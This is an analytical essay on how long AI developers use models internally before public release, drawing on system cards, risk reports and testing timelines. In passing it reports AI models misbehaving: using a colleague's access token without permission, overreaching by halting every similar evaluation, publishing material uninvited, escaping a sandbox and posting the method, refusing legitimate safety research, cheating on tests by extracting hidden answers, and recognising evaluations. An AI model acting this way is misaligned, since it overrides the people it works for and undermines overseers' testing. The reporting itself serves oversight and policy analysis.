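There is little evidence of how long Claude Opus 4.5 existed before its release on 24 November 2025. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the next model mentions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 4.5 before release. The institute found that the model sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons, a problem Anthropic had missed. The dates of the test are not public.

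Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. Its public web data ended in May 2025, more than eight months before the release. That gap is weak evidence of how long the model existed before release, because Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in the meantime and described the two models as similar in their training.

The system card is more useful because it dates some of the outside access:

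- Apollo Research received an early checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January.
- In the week of 26 January, Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 in conversations with users of its website and app.
- The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot for three working days, on dates Anthropic did not give.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another government body, tested the model for biological risks within one week, also undated.

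A working version therefore existed at least 12 days before the release. The comparison with users gave the public very limited access, since people could not choose the new model. Some customers also had earlier versions. In Anthropic's *Behind the model launch*, an engineer at Shopify describes having Opus 4.6 translate a large software library into another programming language, but gives no date.

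Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests but declined to give a formal assessment. The model often remarked that it was being evaluated, and Apollo thought it would take significant time to design experiments that got around this. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford's complaint that outside testers had no time for meaningful tests. Apollo got access less than two weeks before the release, which supports his complaint, at least in Apollo's case.

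Anthropic's staff had more time with the model, but the company has not disclosed how much. They widely used several successive snapshots during late training, so internal use probably lasted at least a few weeks (speculative).

Staff used Opus 4.6 long enough before its release to see some of its faults. In one case, the model needed to submit code to GitHub but had not been logged in. It searched the company's systems, found an access token, identified it as someone else's and used it without asking. The public learned of this from the system card on release day.

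Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 "shortly after the launch", and the first version is dated 11 February. On 12 March, five weeks after the release, METR (2026) published an outside review of Anthropic's argument that the model was safe. This was faster than for Opus 4, whose pilot report Anthropic finalised only in October 2025, five months after the model came out. In both cases, staff and customers were already using the model, so the review could influence only later decisions.

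In its February risk report, Anthropic ranked no internal model above Opus 4.6. The report also lists Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February, so customers probably had the company's best working model until about a week before Claude Mythos Preview went into wide internal use.

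## Claude Mythos, Fable and the unreleased Model 2

Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February 2026. The public never got access to that model, so the interval between its internal use and public release has no end date. The public got access to a successor, Claude Fable 5, in June, lost it after three days and regained it on 1 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
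|---|---|
| About 23 February | A small group at Anthropic starts a 24-hour review of an early Mythos Preview |
| 24 February | Staff get the early version; Anthropic publishes a risk report that does not cover it |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it to selected partners |
| 28 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8 and says Mythos-level models will follow within weeks |
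| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general sale; selected partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off both models after a US government order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 15 July | Coverage date of Anthropic's next risk report; Model 2 is in heavy internal use |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes that report and discloses Model 2 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 |

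### The 24-hour review and the six weeks after it

Anthropic staff could start using a snapshot of earlier models, including in coding agents that work with little supervision, as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of those agents for 24 hours and gave it only to a small testing group.

Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests that staff had sent to coding agents, checked whether the model was deliberately failing tests to hide dangerous abilities, and pressed it to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. Research leaders reviewed the findings before letting staff use the model in agents.

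The review added about a day to the schedule, too little to matter for the interval. It is useful for dating because someone had to decide on a particular day that wide use could begin. It also shows that Anthropic had a working version by about 23 February, though the pretraining run behind that version could have finished weeks or months earlier.

The restricted release came on 7 April. Adding the days left in February, all of March and seven days of April gives the length of internal use up to that point:

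4 + 31 + 7 = 42 days

Anthropic shared earlier versions of the model with a few pilot users outside the company, so the time from wide internal use to first outside access was shorter than 42 days.

The version that staff used in February also differed from the one partners received in April, because Anthropic was still training the model. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions. When a researcher asked one early version to stop a single evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation running at the company. Another early version was preparing material for an employee and posted it on a public web page, though the employee had not wanted it published. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its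 method on several public websites without being asked.

Anthropic changed the training several times with such behaviour in mind, and it saw nothing as severe from the final version. The 24-hour review had caught none of the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only after staff began using the model under monitoring. Anthropic later concluded that it had tested the model too little on long tasks. Part of the six weeks therefore went into finding and fixing faults, so the finished Mythos Preview may have existed for much less than 42 days before partners got it.

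Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that by April, staff were using the model for research, model training, security and safeguards.

Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision. In June it offered the model's existing users an upgrade to Mythos 5. The internal-use interval for Mythos Preview is therefore censored, probably permanently, and the 42 days cover only the time until its restricted release.

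### What the 105 days to Fable 5 measure

Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public, was released on 9 June, 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview in February. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) uses "Mythos-class" for a tier of models above the Opus class, of which Mythos Preview was the first. Fable 5 is a newer model than Mythos Preview, and is the same model as Mythos 5 with different safeguards. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, and charged less than half as much for it.

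The 105 days are therefore the wait for a level of ability. Anthropic's programmers started using the model on 24 February, and customers could first buy something as good on 9 June. This interval is perhaps closer to what people mean when they wonder how far ahead AI companies are. Comparing it with the two to six and a half weeks estimated for GPT-6 Astra would be misleading, because that estimate is for the wait for one model.

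Security researchers and biologists had to wait longer, because Fable 5's safeguards redirected many of their requests to Opus 4.8. At launch, this happened to most biology and chemistry requests, even harmless ones. But Anthropic reported that more than 95% of all sessions had no redirected requests, so the wait ended in June for most customers.

The 105 days consist of 42 before the restricted release and 63 after it, when chosen partners had Mythos Preview and ordinary customers had no model of its class. Anthropic said it needed stronger safeguards before it could end those 63 days of restricted access. When it launched Opus 4.8, it cited "swift progress" on the safeguards, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported its plan for a wide release. Fable 5 came out 12 days later. In the month before the launch, the company had moved staff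 from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

Cost may have mattered too. Fable 5 sold for less than half the price of Mythos Preview and was presumably cheaper to run, but Anthropic still worried about having enough computing capacity. It planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for it separately. Even with perfect safeguards in April, Anthropic might not have been able to serve Mythos Preview to everyone.

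The wait for Fable 5 itself was probably much shorter than 105 days. Outside organisations, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to break its safeguards in the "weeks" before the launch. If that means at least two weeks, a working version existed by 26 May. On 7 April, Anthropic had called Mythos Preview its most capable model to date, which suggests it had not yet finished Fable 5, the slightly stronger successor. On these assumptions, the finished model existed for two to nine weeks before release (speculative). Staff could have used earlier snapshots for longer.

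### The question about 24 February

On the day it opened Mythos Preview to staff, Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and the first risk report under it. (The report gives only the month, but readers who followed its publication put it on 24 February.) In the report's introduction, Anthropic wrote that it had considered all its models, including those it ran only internally. In an appendix that categorizes the models it serves, it wrote that none of the internal ones "currently have capabilities beyond that of Claude Opus 4.6". The report does not list Mythos. Six weeks later, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6.

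Critics noticed the coincidence after the Mythos system card came out. They thought Mythos obviously posed enough extra risk for the new policy to require Anthropic to include it in the report. They argued that Anthropic could hardly have thought Mythos was an ordinary model, because it had seen large gains in capability during training and had been worried enough to create a new safety review. Some suspected that the company had timed the internal launch to keep Mythos out of the report. Others asked whether the launch would have broken the previous version of the policy, which Anthropic replaced that same day.

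An innocent explanation is at least as plausible. The policy left that judgement to Anthropic, which may not have made it by 24 February. The company had apparently not announced the publication date in advance, so it could have moved either event without anyone noticing. If it had wanted to keep Mythos clearly outside the report, it could have waited until 25 February to give staff the model. Because it published the report and gave staff the model on the same day, outsiders cannot tell which came first, and it attracted suspicion that a one-day delay would have avoided. A report of more than 100 pages also takes a long time to write, so Anthropic may have finished the list of models before Mythos was ready for staff.

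Anthropic's April documents contain evidence for both sides, although the relevant passages are not replies to the critics. The company wrote that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them internally. If so, it could honestly have left Mythos out. But it also wrote that early signs of very strong general capabilities during training had prompted the 24-hour review. The *Alignment Risk Update* rated the risk of harm from misalignment as very low but higher than for previous models. That supports the critics' view that Mythos added risk, but not their suspicion about what Anthropic knew in February.

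It is therefore difficult to show that Anthropic breached the policy, but its sentence about internal models is harder to defend. That sentence may have been literally true if Anthropic wrote it before "serving" Mythos to anyone beyond a small testing group. Even so, without an extra line of explanation, a reader on 24 February would have concluded that Anthropic had nothing better than Opus 4.6, when the company had just finished reviewing a model it expected to be much better.

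### The June interruption

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the export control directive, which cited national security, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

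The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest explanation, though Anthropic is a party to the dispute. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

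Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that if a narrow bypass like this one justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model, because no known safeguard resists every attack. It nevertheless trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did.

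The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. That was 18 days after Fable 5 was withdrawn, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days without it. Those who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer because Anthropic restored its own services first.

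Fable 5's release date is still 9 June under the rule used for Gemini, because that was the first day an ordinary customer could use it. Counting to 1 July would lengthen the interval from the start of Mythos Preview's internal use from 105 days to 127, but it would treat a government order issued after the release as part of Anthropic's wait. The 19 lost days matter a great deal, however, when measuring how long the public had access to Mythos-class models, because by the end of June the public had been able to use one for only three days.

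The order also affected internal use, because it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees but not its American ones. From 12 to 26 June, the American employees may therefore have been able to use a model that no customer could, although customers had used it earlier that month.

After the dispute, Anthropic promised government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. The partners could test each model and its safeguards before a broad release. The first outside user of a future Claude model may therefore often be a government, and the date it gets access may not be public.

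### Claude models released after Mythos Preview

The 42-day interval is a poor guide to how long Anthropic normally uses a Claude model internally before outsiders get it. Mythos Preview was a larger advance than most of its predecessors and the first model to go through the new review, and Anthropic decided not to sell it.

The evidence for later models is less exact. The Opus 4.7 system card mentions internal use only vaguely and gives no start date. Anthropic already had results from monitoring internal use when it published the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so staff must have been using some version in August at the latest, and probably earlier.

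Opus 5 came out after 15 July, Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. These dates mark only the end of each internal-use interval. Staff can start using a model before its predecessor goes on sale, as they did with Tern's successor, so the previous release date is not the earliest possible start. Fable 5.1's interval could therefore be longer than the 84 days between its launch and Fable 5's, and Fable 5.2's could be longer than the 69 days between its launch and Fable 5.1's.

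Anthropic should have better dates in its files. The company said it would repeat the review before internal deployment for future models, which would create a record of the day wide internal use of each model could begin. Where a system card gives that day, it is much better evidence than anything inferred from release dates.

### Model 2

The public learned of Model 2 from the risk report of 14 August. The Next Web noted that the period covered by the report ended on 15 July, so the model had been in internal use for at least 30 days before the public knew of it, and possibly longer. This use went beyond testing. According to Axios, staff were using both Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for programming, agent work and generating data.

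Anthropic considered Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and noticeably better for many internal tasks, but not a leap like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The measurements thezvi cites from the report suggest very different leads. On Anthropic's general capabilities index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

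Both results could be right if Model 2 is unusually good at Anthropic's own work. thezvi guesses that Anthropic did not give the model the full range of general skills because it never meant to sell it. If so, the index understates the model's value to staff. The research test is also an imperfect guide, since Mythos 5 scored lower on it than the older Mythos Preview, although Anthropic considered Mythos 5 at least comparable overall. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements between models.

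The August report also mentions a Model 1, roughly as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely even inside the company. Since few employees may use an unreleased model, counting unreleased models would be a poor way to measure how far ahead of the public the staff are.

Anthropic says Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release. That plausibly explains why the model exists, but it is a weaker reason for keeping it internal. Staff use the model heavily for real work, so it evidently does something customers would pay for.

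thezvi suggests several possible reasons. Model 2 may be too specialised to make a good product, Anthropic may consider it too dangerous, or the company may fear that releasing it would speed up its competitors. thezvi also points to the relatively low adoption of Fable 5 as a reason to hold back a model of this kind. Specialisation fits the test results best, but they don't rule out the other explanations.

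Anthropic's staff used Model 2 for everyday work, whereas DeepMind's staff did not use Gopher this way. Neither company ever planned to release its model. If Anthropic had still not released Model 2 by 5 December 2026, the model had been in internal use for at least 143 days, longer than the 105 days between Mythos Preview's internal launch and Fable 5's release.

The public may nevertheless have gained access to a model as capable as Model 2 much earlier. On 1 September, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of its "latest and most capable" language model. If that is literally true, customers got a better model than Model 2, except for restricted uses, 48 days after the report's coverage date. But Anthropic may have meant only the most capable model it sells. Fable 5.1 is probably not Model 2 under another name, because Anthropic said it had no plans to release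 Model 2 just 18 days before it launched Fable 5.1.

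## Release cadence and testing time under competition

While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, the company publicly released two weaker models, Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Anyone who followed only the launches could have concluded that Anthropic was releasing its best model every six weeks.

### How often companies release models

Published figures for release cadence differ greatly because they include different sets of models. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship models from seven companies between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* uses a broader list of 223 models from ten developers, 63 of them from OpenAI. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker*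 includes so many variants that it lists 32 releases in 180 days for OpenAI alone.

Industry totals also rise when more companies join. If eight companies each release a model every two months, a new one appears about once a week, though no company has become faster. Segreto therefore also gives the average gap between releases for individual companies. OpenAI's was 103 days in 2024, 52 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, and Anthropic's was 116, 55 and 29. The 2024 averages match the dates of only three releases from each company, so each is an average of two gaps. The 2025 averages match the release dates only if small models such as o3-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 count as flagships.

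The table below uses a stricter rule, counting a model only if ordinary customers could use it and it was at the top of the company's range when it came out. Smaller models, special versions for vetted users and higher-effort settings of the same model don't count. Each gap between releases is listed under the year of the later one. Most dates are those given earlier or in Epoch AI's database. The dates for GPT-4 Turbo (6 November 2023) and Claude 2.1 (21 November 2023) are the commonly reported ones, and the date for GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) is that of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

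| Year | OpenAI models counted | Median gap | Anthropic models counted | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | 237 days (one gap) | Claude, Claude 2, Claude 2.1 | 126 days |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1 | 122 days | Claude 3 Opus, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 108 days |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 84 days | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 75 days |
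| 2026, to 17 November | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 56½ days | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 | 69½ days |

Both companies sped up, but to about one main release every two months rather than one a month. The gaps between OpenAI's main releases in 2026 were 56, 28, 49, 77, 57 and 74 days, so it was slower in the second half of the year than in the first. Google did not clearly speed up releases of its top models. It took 238 days to go from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, and 236 to go from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon. The investor Tunguz also found that the overall release rate was flat from November 2025, based on a catalogue of models from the major companies.

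### Why a faster cadence doesn't prove a shorter wait

Suppose a company finishes training a model every two months and holds each one for six.

| Model | Training ends | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31 January | 31 July |
| B | 31 March | 30 September |
| C | 31 May | 30 November |

Suppose a company releases a new model every two months and holds each one for six months before release. When model A comes out, the staff already have models B and C and are finishing a fourth. If the company used to release a model every four months after holding it for four, it now releases models twice as often, but the public waits 50% longer for each one.

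If the company then decides to hold models for only two months, it releases the backlog, so several models come out close together, and then goes back to one release every two months. A change in the wait therefore causes only a brief burst or pause in releases. A lasting change in cadence reflects a change in how often the company finishes a model.

The time between releases doesn't limit how long a model exists before the public can use it, because the leading developers start work on a new model before releasing the previous one. Astra was already in reinforcement learning on 20 July 2026, 11 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6.

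*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers not use a snapshot internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days after they register it with an auditor. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Developers could continue training in the meantime, so the rule could delay every model without making releases less frequent. annawang also considered blocking the training of the next snapshot, which would slow the release cadence, but rejected this partly because developers would then submit fewer snapshots for testing.

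### How long outside testers get

Outside testing is more direct evidence, because testers need a working version and usually finish before release. Most of the testing periods below come from system cards and METR's reports, as compiled by miclchen with help from an AI model and some spot checks.

| Model | Released | Tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2½ months before release |
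| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
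| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. The large drop is between GPT-4o and o1-preview, and it is partly due to a difference in the kind of test. The GPT-4o figure covers many people trying successive snapshots while OpenAI was still training the model, whereas METR ran a defined set of tests on o1-preview. METR's time with OpenAI's models then rose from six days to about three weeks in 2025 before falling to two weeks. The UK institute had only days with each Claude model. Developers choose which testing periods to disclose, so the undisclosed ones could be shorter or longer.

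Nearly all the periods are shorter than 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most serious risks. METR got access to GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before its release, but it is unclear whether that access lasted the whole time. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), testers who have three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses with standard methods, but they usually can't design new tests, build software suited to the model or repeat a test that failed.

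Testing dates also show the minimum time that some models existed before release. The UK institute began one test of Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025, 11 days before its release. METR (2026) tested the final snapshot of GPT-5.6 Sol and published its evaluation on 26 June, so OpenAI had the finished model at least 13 days before ordinary customers did. No equally firm minimum is available for OpenAI's previous five releases.

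### The Financial Times report

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) describes the newspaper's sources as eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called the change "reckless".

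OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing unfinished snapshots instead of the model it would release. According to The Decoder, the company answered that the snapshots were nearly identical to the final versions.

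The article's claim that testers had only days is well supported, since METR had earlier received just six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5. The comparison with GPT-4's six months exaggerates the fall in testing time, because OpenAI was still turning GPT-4 into a usable assistant during that period. METR also worked on o3 for two to three weeks before its release, which came a few days after the article, so at least one tester had more time than the headline suggests.

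OpenAI's reply is more convincing for its own tests than for outside ones. A company can automatically rerun the same questions on every snapshot, but outside experts also search for dangers that no existing question covers, and the company can't automate that search.

### Complaints and new arrangements in 2026

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported continuing complaints from testers, some of whom said they now had days to test models, where they used to have weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to a model and quickly reached its usage limit, so a week of access could mean much less than a week of testing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to the fact that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side."

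More testing time would not solve every evaluation problem. METR detected a higher rate of cheating on its software tasks from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that testing should move into the training period, because a misaligned model could already do harm at that stage. On 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked every frontier company to let independent evaluators work inside the company and keep editorial control of their findings. Four days later, OpenAI promised to let outside groups assess its models during training, but *OpenAI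 will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company had named no partners and set no terms of access.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, and METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Four months is longer than any testing period in the table, but the work is not tied to one model's launch. The arrangement could therefore give outsiders much more time without delaying any release.

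Government testing could add to the wait. A US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Because 30 days is the maximum, a company that offered two might still comply. OpenAI said it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The government finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear which models the framework covered.

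### Whether competition is the cause

Companies now hold the lead for less time than they once did. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for about a year. The longest lead since then, o1's, lasted a little over three months. A company that expects a rival to overtake it within weeks loses more by delaying a release.

Rival companies also often launch models close together. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the same day Anthropic released Opus 4.6. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) recounts that on 1 September, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and OpenAI announced Astra's critical rating within a few hours of each other. Astra became available to the public three days later.

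Some releases would fall close together by chance. In the cadence table, each company has six releases in the first 321 days of 2026. The days within three days of an OpenAI release make up about 13% of that period, so on average 0.8 of Anthropic's six releases would fall on those days by chance. Two did, and at least two would do so by chance roughly one time in six. That is weak evidence of coordination or reaction. Even if a company timed its launch to answer a rival, it may have moved the date by only a few days.

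Developers' own statements are stronger evidence, but they are mixed. Anthropic explained in 2023 that it released Claude once public models had come closer to it, so competition was a direct cause of that wait ending. But in 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI delayed Astra, even though both companies faced more competitors than before.

Much of the faster cadence comes from small updates, which can make releases more frequent without changing how long companies hold a new model. Segreto attributes part of the recent acceleration to companies selling improvements as they finish them instead of saving them for one annual flagship. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page fits this account. It lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to Astra's system card and shows two October updates to GPT-6 Luna. Some apparent releases involve no new model. GPT-5.5 Pro has its own entry in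 Epoch AI's database, but it is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with more computing power for each answer.

Large improvements come less often than launches. In the data Tunguz used, the frontier rose by three points or more about every three and a half months. Some earlier updates had aims other than greater capability. SemiAnalysis describes GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o as attempts to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster.

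The two explanations are compatible, because a company may sell small updates to keep customers from leaving for a rival. A small update could also justify a shorter test if testers had already examined the base model thoroughly. That justification is weak for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released even though Apollo had needed much more time to assess it. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before its launch, so the launch date doesn't seem to have cut that test short.

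## How developers describe their internal lead

In mid-2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Fortune that the capable models in the company's labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. Willison (2024) quoted the remark on his blog on 9 July 2024. Murati thought a small gap was good because people who use AI get an intuitive sense of what it can do and can prepare for more advanced versions.

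The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, saw the remark as confirmation that progress had plateaued and accused OpenAI of bluffing. Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were still promising major advances.

The release of o1-preview that September contradicted Marcus's reading. OpenAI had demonstrated the Q* prototype earlier in the year, but Murati may still have been sincere. OpenAI had only just begun training its next frontier models, so they were not yet usable, and she may have thought of the prototype as a research project. Her remark could have been true of general ability but misleading about mathematics.

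### A test for such statements

Three questions help to decide how much a claim about an internal lead is worth:

1. Does the speaker mean a finished model, a research version or a model the company expects to have? A company could put a finished model on sale next week. A research version may be brilliant in one field and too erratic or expensive to sell, and an expected model may turn out worse than hoped.
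2. Is the lead in months or in capability? Nobody can convert one into the other without knowing how fast models are improving. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) has an accurate headline, but thezvi equated Model 2's lead on Anthropic's general index to only about a month of progress.
3. What does the speaker gain by saying it? A large lead impresses investors and recruits, while a small one reassures people who worry about secret AI. A claim is more believable when it costs the speaker something.

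Murati's remark let Marcus argue that OpenAI had run out of ideas, but it also supported her case that OpenAI was bringing the public along. She gave no length of time, so "not that far" could mean a few weeks or most of a year.

### OpenAI's claims, from GPT-5 to Astra

Altman gave a different account a little over a year later. "We have better models, and we just can't offer them," he told reporters at a dinner in August 2025, blaming a shortage of computing capacity. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) also reports that he predicted there that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

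Altman's claim that OpenAI had better models but lacked the chips to offer them was probably true. A few weeks earlier, the company had announced the experimental model that reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. But that was a research version, and Altman did not name the models he meant or say how much better they were. He also had an obvious reason to mention them, because they helped justify buying more chips. If the models were better mainly because they used far more computing power for each answer, the lead was partly due to OpenAI running models that cost too much to offer widely.

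He made a bigger claim on 2 September 2026, the day before OpenAI launched Astra. In an interview with Axios (2026), he asked people to take his word that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". It is unclear whether he meant Astra, its successors or both. Since he said "coming soon", he may also have been describing models that OpenAI expected to have but had not yet finished.

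Six days later, OpenAI credited its Navier–Stokes solution to a model significantly more capable than Astra, so at least one better research version did exist. That result is much stronger evidence than the interview because mathematicians can check a proof, but it doesn't measure the model's lead precisely. Liberty notes that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once, which few customers could afford with any model.

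Altman told Axios that he expected progress on alignment and safety to determine OpenAI's pace from then on. If he is right, the internal lead will widen whenever OpenAI's models improve faster than its ability to control them, unless the company also slows training. He spoke at a G20 meeting, weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and wanted to present the company as responsible. A warning about powerful models suited that purpose and was good publicity for Astra.

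#### The post by the head of Codex

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" on 5 September, just after it reached ordinary subscribers. He added that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI had moved some plans forward by six months, from the middle of 2027 to DevDay, its developer conference.

Sottiaux was talking about a real model that his readers could try. But his six-month figure describes OpenAI's plans, and doesn't show that Astra was six months ahead of other models or that OpenAI had it for six months. It is only a rough description of those plans, because DevDay took place on 29 September, eight or nine months before mid-2027.

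Taken literally, the post implies an enormous gain in speed. Suppose OpenAI's staff got wide access to Astra between 20 July and 20 August, the speculative range given earlier. They then had 71 to 40 days until DevDay to finish work that they would otherwise have finished around 30 June 2027, after 345 to 314 days:

345 ÷ 71 ≈ 4.9 and 314 ÷ 40 ≈ 7.9

The work would have gone five to eight times as fast as planned. Astra could explain much of that speedup, but not necessarily all of it. Some engineers may have had the model earlier, and OpenAI may have added people to these projects or reduced their scope. Sottiaux also chose which plans to mention, and he had a coding product to sell that now ran on Astra. The post is poor evidence of how far ahead the unreleased model was, though it does strongly suggest that staff found it extremely useful.

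### What Amodei says Anthropic gave up

Dario Amodei usually mentions Anthropic's lead when he describes what the company lost by waiting. He said on a podcast that "probably the world gained a few months" from the decision to hold the first Claude until after ChatGPT came out. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that he thinks Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of that decision. Nobody can check his estimate of a few months, because it depends on how competitors would have reacted to an earlier launch.

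He made a similar argument in a post on X on 21 October 2026 about the wait from February to June for a Mythos-class model. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. In *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, Constantin (2026) rounds the 105-day wait up to four months.

Amodei meant a lead over competitors. Holding a model back reduces that lead, because rivals keep working, but it preserves or widens the gap between the models a company's staff can use and those its customers can use. Readers can easily confuse the two when an executive speaks only of "our lead".

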